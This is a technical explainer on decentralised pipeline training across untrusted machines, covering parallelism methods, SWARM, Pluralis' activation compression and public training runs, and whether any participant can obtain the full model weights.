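# Training across untrusted nodes without giving any node the full model weights

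## How a model is split across machines, and what each machine sees

Decentralised training uses many machines, owned by different people and connected over the internet, to train one neural network. A large network does not fit on one such machine, so each machine holds only a part. Much of the work in this field aims to make training cheaper or to let more people take part. Some researchers see another use for the split. If nobody ever holds the whole network, perhaps nobody can copy it, and people can use it only through the machines that jointly run it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed such models so that the people who supply the computing power could charge for access. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) then set out a concrete scheme.

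Whether training can keep the full weights from every node depends on how the model is split. A node is a machine taking part in the training, and one participant may run several. A node's shard is the part of the model it stores. But a node also handles numbers outside its shard, and it could save those too.

### One training step

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its own weights, which are also numbers, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The lists passed between layers are called activations.

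In a toy network of four layers, each layer multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 3, 0.5 and 4. In the forward pass, an input of 1 produces activations of 2, 6 and 3, then an output of 12. If the training data give 10 as the right answer, the output is too high by 2, and the loss, a measure of the error (here half the squared difference), is also 2.

The backward pass computes each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The calculation starts at the output with the error of 2. Layer 4 multiplies this error by its input activation, 3, to get a gradient of 6. It also multiplies the error by its weight, 4, and sends 8 back to layer 3. Layer 3's input was 6, so its gradient is 48, and it sends back 8 × 0.5 = 4. Layer 2 gets a gradient of 8 and sends back 12, and layer 1 gets a gradient of 12. The work can be split by depth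 because each layer uses only its own weight, the activation from the layer before and the number sent back from the layer after.

Finally, every weight moves a small step against its gradient. With a step of one thousandth of the gradient, the weights become 1.988, 2.992, 0.452 and 3.994, and the same input now gives about 10.74 instead of 12. Real training repeats this in batches over a huge number of examples.

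Practical systems rarely update weights using the gradient alone. An optimizer such as Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the step size. These averages, called the optimizer state, take more memory than the weights. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, counts 16 bytes per weight under a common convention: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB before counting activations, while the graphics processors (GPUs) that Mehta takes as standard have 80 GB each. Time is as much of an obstacle as memory. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take about 288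 years on one V100 GPU.

### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers developed the main methods of splitting a model across machines for use in data centres, where one owner controls every machine. They wanted to save memory and time, and had no reason to keep the weights off any machine. The methods differ a good deal in what they would reveal to the operator of an untrusted node.

| Method | What a node stores | What it receives temporarily | What crosses the network | Weights a node sees |
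|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, with all optimizer state | Summed gradients for the whole model | Gradients | All, at all times |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of every layer, with its optimizer state | The rest of each layer, while it computes that layer | Weights and gradients | All, usually a layer at a time |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer, with its optimizer state | Sums of the nodes' partial results | Partial activations and the matching backward signals | Its own slices |
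| Pipeline parallelism | A block of whole layers, with its optimizer state | Activations from the block before, backward signals from the block after | Activations and backward signals | Its own block |

In data parallelism, every node has a full copy of the model and works on its own examples. The nodes then combine their gradients through an all-reduce, which sums numbers across machines and returns the total to all of them, so that every copy makes the same update. For a 70-billion-weight model on eight nodes, Mehta calculates that each node sends 245 GB per step. Long puts an ordinary internet connection at 100 MB per second and data-centre links at 200 GB per second. At those speeds, the exchange takes about forty minutes over the internet and a little over a second in the data centre. Compressing the gradients shortens both times. Data parallelism doesn't keep the model secret, because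 any participant can copy it at any moment.

In fully sharded data parallelism, each node permanently stores only a slice of every layer, but it still receives the complete layers during training. It needs them because it processes its own examples through the whole network. In Mehta's example, sharding reduces the memory per node from 1,120 to 140 GB. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the manual page for one common implementation, describes the sequence. Just before a layer computes, the nodes perform an all-gather, sending one another their slices until each node has the complete layer. After the computation, each node frees the slices that are not its own. The nodes normally gather the layer again for the backward pass, then add up their gradients, with each node keeping only the portion for its own slice. Mehta calls this placement "sharded-with-gather" and puts the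 traffic at about 368 GB per node per step, 50% more than in plain data parallelism.

So sharded storage does not hide the weights. Nodes free the gathered slices to save memory, but an altered program could write each layer to disk as it arrives and have the entire model after one forward pass. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which fits on a laptop's drive. Even the standard software sometimes sends all the weights to every node. In *Getting Started with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2)*, Feng, Constable and Mao save a complete copy of the model by having all nodes gather each full weight matrix. One node then stores the matrix and the others run an instruction to delete it, so among untrusted nodes the model's secrecy would depend on that instruction being followed.

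Training described as "sharded" may not divide the weights at all. *ZeRO* (2019), an early paper on sharding, includes a variant that divides only the optimizer state. With 64 nodes, this variant cuts the memory for a model of 7.5 billion weights from 120 to 31.4 GB per node, but each node still keeps every weight.

Tensor parallelism also gives each node a slice of every layer, but the nodes never gather the slices, because the matrices are cut so that each node can compute with its own. Narayanan and colleagues describe this for a block that multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. Node 1 holds the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, and node 2 holds the other halves. Each node runs X through its half of A, the nonlinear function, and its half of B to get a partial result. The two partial results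 add up to exactly the output of the undivided block. Only these partial results cross the network, so node 1 never receives node 2's weights, but it does see the complete activations that enter and leave every such block.

The technique is slow because the nodes must wait for every all-reduce. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model of 80 layers needs 320 for each portion of data. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a training system built on PyTorch, gives the usual limit as a single server with eight GPUs. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training on unreliable machines, calculates that at 500 megabits per second the technique would become practical only for layers more than 65,000 units wide.

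That leaves pipeline parallelism as the natural choice for a network of untrusted nodes. It cuts the model by depth into S stages, each a block of consecutive layers. If each layer of the toy network is on its own node, the third node stores the weight 0.5. In the forward pass it receives 6 and sends on 3, and in the backward pass it receives 8 and sends back 4. It can calculate its own gradient and update its weight without receiving the other layers' weights, which are 2, 3 and 4. The node with the first stage also sees the training text, and the node with the last stage sees the right answers.

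The pipeline traffic is modest. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a set of activations as the number of text sequences, times the length of each, times the width of the activations, times the bytes per number. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, that is about 34 MB, which takes a third of a second to send over Long's internet connection. A single transformer layer of the same width has roughly 800 million weights by Mehta's rule of thumb, or 1.6 GB. The comparison over a whole step depends on how many sequences a batch contains. In the largest run that Narayanan and colleagues describe, which trained a model of a trillion weights on 3,072 GPUs, they measured less pipeline traffic (892 GB per second) than data-parallel traffic (13 TB per second).

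In a pipeline, the fourth node has nothing to do until the first three have finished. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reduces this idle time by cutting each batch into micro-batches, so that the first node can start on the next micro-batch while the second works on the previous one. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time. For four stages, that is three eighths with eight micro-batches and under a tenth with thirty-two. In the paper's test on GPUs without fast direct links, a 24-layer transformer still ran 3.3 times faster on eight GPUs than on two. Those GPUs were all in one computer, so the test shows some tolerance for slower links but not whether the method would work over home broadband.

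Large systems combine these methods. Long and colleagues consider an arrangement in which R copies of each stage, called replicas, run in parallel, both for speed and so that losing one node does not destroy part of the model. Nodes that serve the same stage hold the same weights and combine their gradients, as in data parallelism, but only for that stage. Models made up of many separate sub-networks, known as experts, can also be split by placing different experts on different machines.

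### Three meanings of "nobody has the model"

In data parallelism, every node always holds the full model weights. In fully sharded training, each node uses all the weights over the course of a pass. In a pipeline with more than one stage, a node never holds all the weights as long as it stays at its stage. Long and colleagues call weights "unmaterializable" when no single participant ever has the full set. This is harder to guarantee than the same property for a single machine, because one participant may control several nodes.

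Nodes that each hold only part of the model can assemble all of it by pooling their shards. In the toy network, four people have the whole model once each shares one number. In a plain pipeline, colluding nodes need only one shard from each stage, however many nodes take part. With 1,000 nodes spread over ten stages, ten colluding nodes are enough if there is one at each stage, and because each stage has about a hundred replicas, many different sets of ten would work. An honest majority can't prevent a minority from pooling shards, even though it may be able to outvote saboteurs.

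Someone might also obtain an equivalent model without having the weights. The toy network multiplies its input by 12, so a customer who sends in a 1 and gets back 12 can build a one-layer network with the weight 12, which behaves identically but shares no weight with the original. Large language models are harder to copy, but distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, also relies on the fact that a buyer wants the model's behaviour rather than its particular weights.

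Long's paper of 2024 contains two definitions that come apart here. One requires that "the full weight set can never be extracted from the protocol". The other requires that no actor or group can extract a usable version for less computing power than training from scratch would take. An imitation leaves the first intact and may well defeat the purpose of the second. It seems better to treat cost as the test, and to call a model unextractable if no participant or coalition can get a usable copy for much less compute than training it anew. Long and colleagues supply a measure for this, the excludability ratio:

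excludability ratio = compute needed to obtain an equivalent copy ÷ compute needed to train the model in the network

The numerator, the cost of copying the model, includes what the copier spends on taking part in the network and on any further training. At a ratio of 0.01, a model trained with $100 million of compute costs $1 million to copy. The ratio covers every way of copying the model, so a strong defence against shard theft does not raise it if imitating the model is cheap.

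### Who takes part, and what everyone knows

An honest participant runs the agreed software and keeps nothing that the software deletes. A coalition is a group of participants who share what they have, whether they planned to from the start or agreed to later. A single actor can also look like a group by registering under several false names, known as Sybil identities. This can get around some protections that apply to each participant separately. For example, Long and colleagues mention a rule that each participant may hold nodes at only one stage, but someone registered under ten names could hold nodes at up to ten stages.

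The analysis assumes that most participants are honest, that the network assigns nodes to stages at random without revealing which stage a node has received, and that any attacker or coalition controls far fewer nodes than the stages and replicas require. The last assumption is plausible for a single intruder in a very large network, but less obviously so for a company that could rent a data centre, or for a coalition that grows once the model has become valuable.

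In this setting, the architecture, training settings, code and data can all be public, and only the weights need protection. An attacker who has collected the shards therefore knows how they fit together. Anyone with enough computing power can also use this public information to repeat the training from the beginning, so the excludability ratio cannot rise much above 1. It falls below 1 wherever a data centre can do the same training more efficiently than the network did.

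## SWARM: pipeline training on unreliable machines

In an ordinary pipeline, if one node leaves, the nodes after it get no input, and one slow node holds back all the others. In a data centre, the owner can buy identical machines and replace the ones that fail. Ryabinin and colleagues designed SWARM for settings where nobody can do this, such as a pool of volunteers' computers or "preemptible" cloud machines, which providers rent out cheaply because they can take them back at any moment.

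SWARM stands for Stochastically Wired Adaptively Rebalanced Model Parallelism. "Stochastically wired" means data take partly random routes through the stages. "Adaptively rebalanced" means nodes move to whichever stage is short of capacity.

### The square-cube law

A slow connection does less harm when a node does a lot of computing for every number it sends. Ryabinin and colleagues show that nodes do this when a model's layers are wide, and call the relationship the square-cube law.

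They derive it from a simplified pipeline in which every stage multiplies an n × n table of inputs by an n × n matrix of weights. Each entry of the output takes n multiplications, and the output has n² entries, so the stage performs n³ multiplications. It then sends the n² results to the next stage. Therefore:

computation ÷ communication = n³ ÷ n² = n

If n doubles, the computation takes eight times as long but the transfer only four times as long, so the node spends a larger share of its time computing.

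In a real transformer, the amount of text in a batch doesn't have to grow with the width. With B sequences of L tokens each and a width of H, most of the multiplications by weights take work proportional to B × L × H², while the activations contain B × L × H numbers. The ratio of work to activations again grows in proportion to the width. The exception is attention, which compares tokens with one another. Its work is proportional to B × L² × H, so its ratio improves with longer sequences but not with a wider model.

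Fully sharded training gains much less from width, because its nodes exchange weights, and the number of weights grows with H². In an earlier draft of the SWARM paper, submitted to a 2022 conference, Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that gathering a model of one billion weights at 100 megabits per second would add 5.5 minutes to every forward and backward pass.

They also measured the effect. In the basic set-up, each of twelve servers had one V100 GPU, held one transformer layer and processed one 512-token sequence at a time over a 500 Mb/s network. A fourth configuration put three layers on each of four servers and compressed the activations to 8 bits per number. The last two columns give the share of time the GPUs spent computing, first with no added latency and then with a 100 ms round-trip delay, roughly the delay between two continents.

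| Configuration | Width | Computing, per batch | Waiting, per batch | GPU utilization | With 100 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 768 | 66 ms | 298 ms | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 568 ms | 1,204 ms | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3-sized layers | 12,288 | 5,317 ms | 1,158 ms | 82.1% | 60.2% |
| Three layers per server, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 7,059 ms | 832 ms | 89.5% | 71.5% |

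With the base model and intercontinental latency, the GPUs would stand idle 97% of the time. GPT-3's layers are 16 times as wide as the base model's, and the computing time rose about 80-fold while the waiting time rose only fourfold. Giving each node several layers, as in the last row, also increases computing time relative to waiting time, because the node computes more between transfers.

These percentages measure only whether a GPU was busy. A GPU can be busy and still run well below its maximum speed, so 82.1% isn't comparable with the utilization figures data centres usually publish, which measure speed against that maximum.

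### A training step

SWARM's nodes keep track of each other through a distributed hash table, a lookup table spread over many machines, rather than through a central server. Each node posts an entry with its stage and address, so anyone looking for a node at stage 2 can find the current ones there. In a later system with a similar structure, nodes renew their entries about every 30 seconds, according to its documentation, Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*. Pluralis is the company where Long and his co-authors develop this kind of training.

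A program called a trainer, which uses no GPU and holds no weights, splits the training text into micro-batches. It sends each one through the stages in order, picking one node at each stage. It may pick different nodes for the next micro-batch, so each "pipeline" lasts for only one micro-batch.

The trainer times every response, keeps a running average for each node, and rotates through the nodes of a stage, giving each one turns in proportion to its speed. If one node needs one second per micro-batch and another needs three, the faster node gets three out of every four micro-batches. Each trainer starts from a random order. The measured time includes network delay, so trainers also tend to send more work to nearby nodes, and two trainers in different regions may rank the same nodes differently.

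If a node does not respond, the trainer bans it for a while, discards its speed estimate and sends the micro-batch to another node at the same stage. The replacement gives the same result because all replicas of a stage hold the same weights. A node can also disappear between the forward and backward passes. In many systems its intermediate results would be lost, but SWARM's nodes recompute these results from the stage's input when the backward signal arrives instead of storing them, so a replacement should need only that input and the signal. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working node and at least one trainer is running.

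Nodes also keep a queue of micro-batches so that they can continue working when the next delivery is late. In the draft, Ryabinin and colleagues tested how much this helps by spreading four transformer layers over 16 GPUs and delaying the network by about 100 ms. At a width of 4,096, SWARM was slightly slower than an implementation of GPipe, the pipeline method for stable hardware, without the delay (2.36 against 2.54 sequences per second), but more than twice as fast with it (2.16 against 0.96). A third method, in which every machine ran all the layers and kept part of the data in ordinary memory, was faster than both at this width, at 3.08 sequences per second. With GPT-3-sized layers, however, it processed only 0.38, against SWARM's 0.56 on the delayed network. SWARM's complexity is therefore justified mainly for large models.

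While micro-batches pass through, each node adds up the gradients for its own weights. Once the nodes have together processed the agreed number of examples, each stage runs its own all-reduce and updates its weights. Averaging within stages is faster than averaging the whole model. With GPT-3-sized layers, it took 442 seconds when each machine held one stage and 1,528 seconds when each held the whole four-layer model. A node that has fallen behind must reload its stage from the others before it can rejoin.

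SWARM's updates are the same as in ordinary training, except for an optional one-step delay that lets nodes start on the next batch while they update their weights. This requires nodes to wait for one another. A follow-up, *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* (Zuo and Avraham, 2025), lets nodes update on their own and synchronise only occasionally. Some gradients then come from outdated weights, and the method compensates by estimating where the weights are heading. On the small WikiText dataset, this cut training time by up to 45.9%. Gensyn's *NoLoCo*, a later method, keeps the random routing but replaces the all-reduce with averaging between random pairs of replicas.

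### How a node gets its stage

Although SWARM's routes are random, each node stays at one stage and keeps the same block of layers until the load across the stages warrants a move.

Nodes move between stages because a pipeline is only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose four stages have ten equally fast nodes each, and one stage loses five. The network still has 35 of its 40 nodes, but its speed has halved. If one node moves over from each of the other stages, the stages have 9, 9, 9 and 8 nodes, and the speed recovers to 80% of the original.

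SWARM makes such moves automatically. Every 300 seconds, the nodes compare the lengths of the stages' queues, which they share through the hash table. A node from the stage with the least work waiting then switches to the stage with the most, and downloads the current weights and optimizer state from the nodes already there. A new node also joins the busiest stage.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with four stages. They replayed the changes in the number of active T4 GPUs over 32 hours of a real training run, choosing at random which stage lost a node. They repeated this ten times and compared the speed with that of an ideal strategy that always had the nodes in the best places.

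| Rebalancing | Whole period | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 99.0% | 45.4% |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Without rebalancing, speed averaged 82.7% of what was attainable, but imbalances built up, and by the last hour the pipeline ran at less than half of the attainable speed. Checking every minute instead of every five brought a small further gain but increased traffic through the hash table.

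This way of assigning stages is nearly the opposite of what secrecy requires. SWARM lacks the random, undisclosed placement that Long and colleagues assume, because each node has access to its stage assignment, the queue lengths are public, and each node applies the rule on its own machine. An owner who modified their node could have it join any stage they chose. Even an honest node receives a complete new shard whenever it moves, so an owner who has kept the old shard then has two.

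### The main training run

In their largest experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.01 billion shared parameters in three pipeline stages. The run took about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4s, a modest type of data-centre GPU. For comparison, they trained the same model with data parallelism on 128 A100s, which are far more powerful. The loss fell in much the same way in both runs.

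The comparison is by training step rather than by time because the two sets of GPUs differ so much in speed. It suggests that random routes and a changing set of machines do not harm learning at this size, but it gives no evidence that SWARM would be as fast as a data centre.

With shared parameters, each stage holds the weights of a single transformer block and applies that block many times, as if it were a stack of separate layers. The model therefore needs as much computation as one roughly twelve times its size, but the nodes only have to average the gradients of one block per stage, which suits a slow network very well. A model with separate weights for every layer would need more traffic within each stage, in proportion to the number of layers, so the run does not show that 400 such machines could train 12 billion distinct weights equally well.

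Accounts of this run give different figures, possibly because the earlier draft describes a slightly different model, with 1.08 billion parameters in four stages of twelve layers. For that version, Ryabinin and colleagues found that the 400 T4s processed 17.6 sequences per second, 92% of what they would have processed without network delays. A group of 56 A100s processed 16.9, only 66% of its speed without delays, because faster GPUs spend more of their time waiting for data. Together the two groups processed 27.3, somewhat less than the sum of their separate speeds. Keeping a T4 at a middle stage fully occupied took about 318 Mb/s of upload and 398 Mb/s of download, even with activations compressed to 8 bits. Many home connections upload far more slowly than that.

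The draft makes the economic case with a smaller model, ALBERT-Large, which the authors trained until it reached a set loss.

| Set-up | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 8 reliable V100s | 175 hours | $1,374 |
| SWARM, 8 preemptible V100s | 193 hours | $1,037 |
| SWARM, 32 preemptible T4s | 141 hours | $498 |

With the same number and type of GPUs, SWARM took 10% longer. The saving comes from the lower rent of cheap machines, which SWARM makes usable.

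These were all rented cloud machines that could disappear without warning, but none had an owner who wanted to sabotage the training or steal the model. The experiments therefore test only how SWARM copes with failure.

### Who receives which numbers

What a participant could learn from SWARM depends on where each set of numbers is sent. Ryabinin and colleagues give two different impressions of the path the activations take. In the main text, they describe nodes sending activations to nodes at the next stage, which suggests a direct transfer. In their appendix's pseudocode, a trainer calls a node at stage 1, receives its output, and then sends that output to a node at stage 2. If SWARM works this way, every activation passes through a trainer.

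The pseudocode is probably the better guide. Trainers need a reply from each node to measure its speed, and if a node fails, they need its input so they can send it to another. SWARM also runs on Hivemind, a software library whose documentation describes the basic operation as a remote call, in which a program uses a layer on another machine as if it were its own, sending it inputs and getting the output back. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of sabotage in pipeline training, likewise describes SWARM's nodes as sending activations and backward signals to trainers, which route them to the next stage. Pluralis documents the same arrangement for its own system, where the trainer calls one node per stage and gets the activations back each time.

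On this reading, the numbers travel as follows.

| What moves | Route | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Trainer to a node at the first stage | Every micro-batch |
| Activations | Node to trainer, then trainer to a node at the next stage | Every micro-batch |
| Backward signals | Node to trainer, then trainer to a node at the previous stage | Every micro-batch |
| Weight gradients | Between nodes at the same stage | Once per batch |
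| Weights and optimizer state | From nodes at a stage to a node that joins it or has fallen behind | On joining, moving or reloading |
| Addresses and queue lengths | Through the hash table, open to all nodes | At regular intervals |

No weights pass through a trainer, and nodes receive weights only for the stage they serve or are about to serve. Nodes share weight gradients only within a stage, so the gradients reveal nothing about the rest of the model. In Pluralis, each node keeps its weight gradients on its own machine and instead averages a rotating 5% of its weights, only with nodes at the same stage. For a stage of 907 million weights, this is about 181 MB per round.

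The trainer, however, has access to more information than any single node. For each of its micro-batches, it has the text, the input and output of every stage before the last, and the backward signals. With a sequence of 512 tokens, a width of 4,096 and one byte per number, the activations at one boundary between stages take only 2.1 MB, so a trainer could store many of them. Someone could use these matched inputs and outputs to try to work out a stage's weights without ever receiving them.

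What each participant can see therefore depends on who runs the trainers. In the draft, every device runs one alongside its share of the model, so each participant holds the weights of one stage but sees samples of the activations from every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead ran SWARM with 32 trainers for 128 nodes. If a single organisation ran all the trainers, ordinary participants would see only the traffic of their own stage, but the organisation would see everything except the weights, and the training would depend on it.

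SWARM has no defence against participants who misuse what they receive, and it does not check what they send. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that a node can return false activations, and the damage may appear only several stages later, where an honest node may get the blame. They propose adding trusted verifiers to the trainers, and they assume that honest participants run the first and last layers.

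None of this is a failure by the standards Ryabinin and colleagues set themselves, because they wanted training to survive when machines are slow, badly connected or suddenly gone. They do not model an attacker, in effect assuming good actors, and they never claim that the weights remain secret.

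## Public training runs in which each participant held one stage

In September 2025, Pluralis opened a training run called Node0 to people with their own GPUs, and it has held two more public runs since. SWARM's routing already allowed machines to join and leave, but SWARM sent full-width activations, which are too large for most home connections.

### One micro-batch on a home connection

Pluralis-8B, the run with the most computation so far, had activations 5,120 numbers wide, and each micro-batch was a single sequence of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the activations at one boundary between stages amount to:

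4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits, or 84 MB

Without compression, this would have taken 3.4 seconds to transfer at 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for joining the run. *Agora*, the technical report on the run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), gives a median computing time of 0.28 seconds per micro-batch at the stages open to the public, so the transfer would have taken about twelve times as long as the computation.

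A node in the middle of the pipeline also sends back a signal of the same size. Each training step used 2,048 sequences, shared among 16 nodes at a stage, so each node would spend about 14 minutes per step uploading at that speed. The run's 60,000 steps would then have taken more than a year and a half, but the run took 40 days.

Rounding numbers from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the data only fourfold, which is not enough to close a gap like this. Rougher methods introduce errors that carry into every later stage. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Protocol Models*, proves that these errors can grow exponentially with depth if the weights and activations are large enough. In its tests on an eight-layer model, none of three standard methods (keeping only the largest numbers, rounding, and low-rank approximation) converged under very strong compression.

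### Sending coordinates instead of activations

Ramasinghe and colleagues change the model so that most of the numbers in the activations become redundant. A transformer layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so at the end of a stage, a token's activations are its embedding (the list of numbers that represented the token at the start) plus everything the layers have added so far. The method confines all these additions to one small subspace, the same for every layer.

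Suppose the activations are two numbers wide and each layer can add only multiples of u = (0.6, 0.8). A token starts as (1, 3), and three layers add 5u, −2u and 4u, giving (1, 3) + 7u = (5.2, 8.6). If the next node knows the starting values and u, the sender only has to transmit the 7.

In a real model, the subspace has k directions out of the d possible ones. A matrix U, of size d × k, lists these directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Every node has a copy. If X is the table of activations and E is the fixed part of the embeddings, including the information about each token's position, the sender calculates

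C = (X − E)U

and the receiver recovers the activations with

X = CUᵀ + E.

C has k numbers per token instead of d. Ramasinghe and colleagues mostly used d = 4,096 and k = 40, a reduction of about a hundredfold. For Pluralis-8B, the same reduction cuts the 3.4 seconds to 0.03.

The layers stay within the subspace because the last matrix in each of their two blocks has all its rows there, and the matrix's output is a combination of those rows. The embeddings are not confined to the subspace, because confining them made the model worse. Instead, each node stores a fixed table of embeddings and looks up E itself. The lookup requires the tokens, so every stage, not just the first, can read the training text. Pluralis trained on public text, but if a network used the same method to serve customers, every stage could read their prompts too.

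Nodes handle backward signals the same way. The sender drops any components outside the subspace, but these would only push the weights in directions that the constraint forbids. In the original version, the nodes also adjust the subspace every 500 steps to follow the gradients.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless because the receiver gets exactly the activations the sender computed, apart from rounding. This is true of the constrained model, but only experiments can show whether that model learns as well as an ordinary one. They have some reason for optimism, since they found that the matrices in question drift towards a few directions even during ordinary training.

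In a simulation with a model of two billion weights, training over 80 Mb/s links processed 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without, compared with 603 on a 100 Gb/s network. The researchers also used compression to train a model of 640 million weights on 12 billion tokens, roughly the optimal amount of text for its size. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.53 on the C4 dataset, compared with 12.61 for the uncompressed model. The largest test spread a model of 8 billion weights over 64 rented GPUs in four cloud regions, with links of 60 to 350 Mb/s. With compression, the model trained as fast as in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

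All of these authors work at Pluralis, but Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, mentions a successful replication outside the company with a billion-weight model. *ResBM* (2026) presents a rival method for reducing the traffic between stages, which a team is building into IOTA, a decentralised training system.

Compression does not reduce the pipeline's idle time. Ajanthan and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with asynchronous updates between stages. Like the asynchronous follow-up to SWARM, their method has to correct for outdated gradients. It uses a form of Nesterov momentum, a standard optimizer technique, to do this. Pluralis reports that the method outperformed both earlier asynchronous methods and the synchronous baseline.

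### Node0 and its successors

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three completed public runs. The table combines that list with the accounts by Snewin and by Avraham and colleagues. The compute figures for the first and third runs are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | September 2026 |
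| Tokens | 36.6 billion | 500 billion | 62.4 billion |
| Duration | Over three weeks | 40 days | Not stated |
| Participation | 303 participants, over 1,700 GPUs | 330 outside nodes from 176 operators | Not stated |
| Compute (operations) | About 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²² | About 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Final training loss | 2.75 | 2.41 | Not stated |

Node0 used the subspace compression, and many of its participants had connections slower than 100 Mb/s. Snewin reports that the loss tracked a centralised baseline. But the model was trained on only about five tokens per weight, a quarter of the 20 that Ramasinghe and colleagues treat as optimal, so the run was more a test of the system than an attempt at a useful model. Nodes at the same stage often failed to average their gradients, and some exchanged only a tenth of the gradient values. The team let training continue with these partial averages and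 occasionally averaged the weights to limit the drift between replicas.

Pluralis-8B had 8.6 billion trainable weights split into seven stages. Pluralis trained it alone for the first 5,000 steps, then let outsiders join. They needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, 200 Mb/s of download bandwidth and a network delay of at most 80 ms. Pluralis accepted only consumer GPUs and one similar data-centre model, the L40S, partly to show that the system does not depend on data-centre hardware.

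A central service called the Authorizer checked these requirements, verified that the node was running an unmodified client program, and assigned it a stage. It admitted about 60 outside nodes at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once, and most rejected requests arrived when the run was full. The run was therefore "permissionless", as Pluralis calls it, only in that anyone could apply. The client check protects the training from altered code, but a node's owner could presumably still copy the shard from the machine's memory. Pluralis' *Overview* of the system lists defence against peers who try to disrupt training as future work.

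The run tolerated turnover well. Outside nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. Throughput stayed at about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of the GPUs' advertised computing power, that is 63% of the throughput Avraham and colleagues take as standard for an H100 cluster. Bandwidth above the minimum did not affect how much work a node did. Nodes with longer delays did less work, though they also tended to have slower GPUs.

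The model's quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues measure it by training loss, which stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster, stopped after 27,000 steps. Because the reference run used the same compression and sparse averaging, the comparison shows the effect of unreliable, scattered machines but not any harm from the compression itself. The smaller experiments are still the best evidence on that. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was supposed to fall almost to zero over 154,900 steps, but the run ended at 60,000, with the rate still above 60% of its peak. Models usually improve as the rate falls, so the same design could probably have produced a better model.

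Pluralis describes the 13-billion-weight run as a systems test. Its main change was to stop routing activations through trainers, which the first two runs had done. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, each node now sends its output directly to a node at the next stage. No trainer can therefore collect the inputs and outputs of the whole pipeline. However, the nodes now depend on a central service, the Metadata Store, for the records they use to find one another and coordinate. Pluralis' home page also mentions a current run but does not give its size.

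### Who had all the weights

One company, Pluralis, had every shard of Pluralis-8B throughout the run because it ran nodes at all seven stages. Avraham and colleagues' own description of the run therefore contradicts their claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Pluralis had the first and last stages to itself, with 8 and 16 nodes, and kept four nodes at each of the five stages in between. Its nodes also saved checkpoints every 500 steps to cloud storage, from which newcomers downloaded the weights for their stage.

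Pluralis opened only the five middle stages to outside participants, and these held 20 of the model's 32 layers. Even if the participants had pooled all their shards, they could not have assembled the full model, because Pluralis kept both ends for itself. This protection works only if everyone trusts Pluralis with the remaining layers.

The training depended on Pluralis as well. On 19 May, just before most outsiders joined, the company's own machines supplied 92% of the computing power, according to its dashboard. That share later fell, but between steps 20,000 and 30,000 the two reserved stages alone accounted for 30%, and the company's total was still a little over half if its other nodes had the same GPUs. Only Pluralis nodes calculated the averages that kept the replicas from drifting apart. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific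 Pluralis nodes", and present full decentralisation as a goal.

It is less clear whether Pluralis joined the stages into a single working model. In Node0, nodes progressed at different rates, so the team saved each stage separately and matched the files by time. Snewin says the team wanted to move these checkpoints into ordinary training software for fine-tuning and evaluation, which would mean assembling the model. For Pluralis-8B, the company published the code, but neither Avraham and colleagues nor the company's list of past runs mentions a release of the weights. The company may have released them elsewhere.

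None of the public runs appears to have used weight-morphing, which is meant to make old shards useless. Long and colleagues cite Node0 as a deployment of the compression, and Avraham and colleagues describe morphing as an extension to Agora. The runs are good evidence that strangers can train a model in stages over the internet, but they did not test whether a network can keep its weights from everyone.

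### Distance from the frontier

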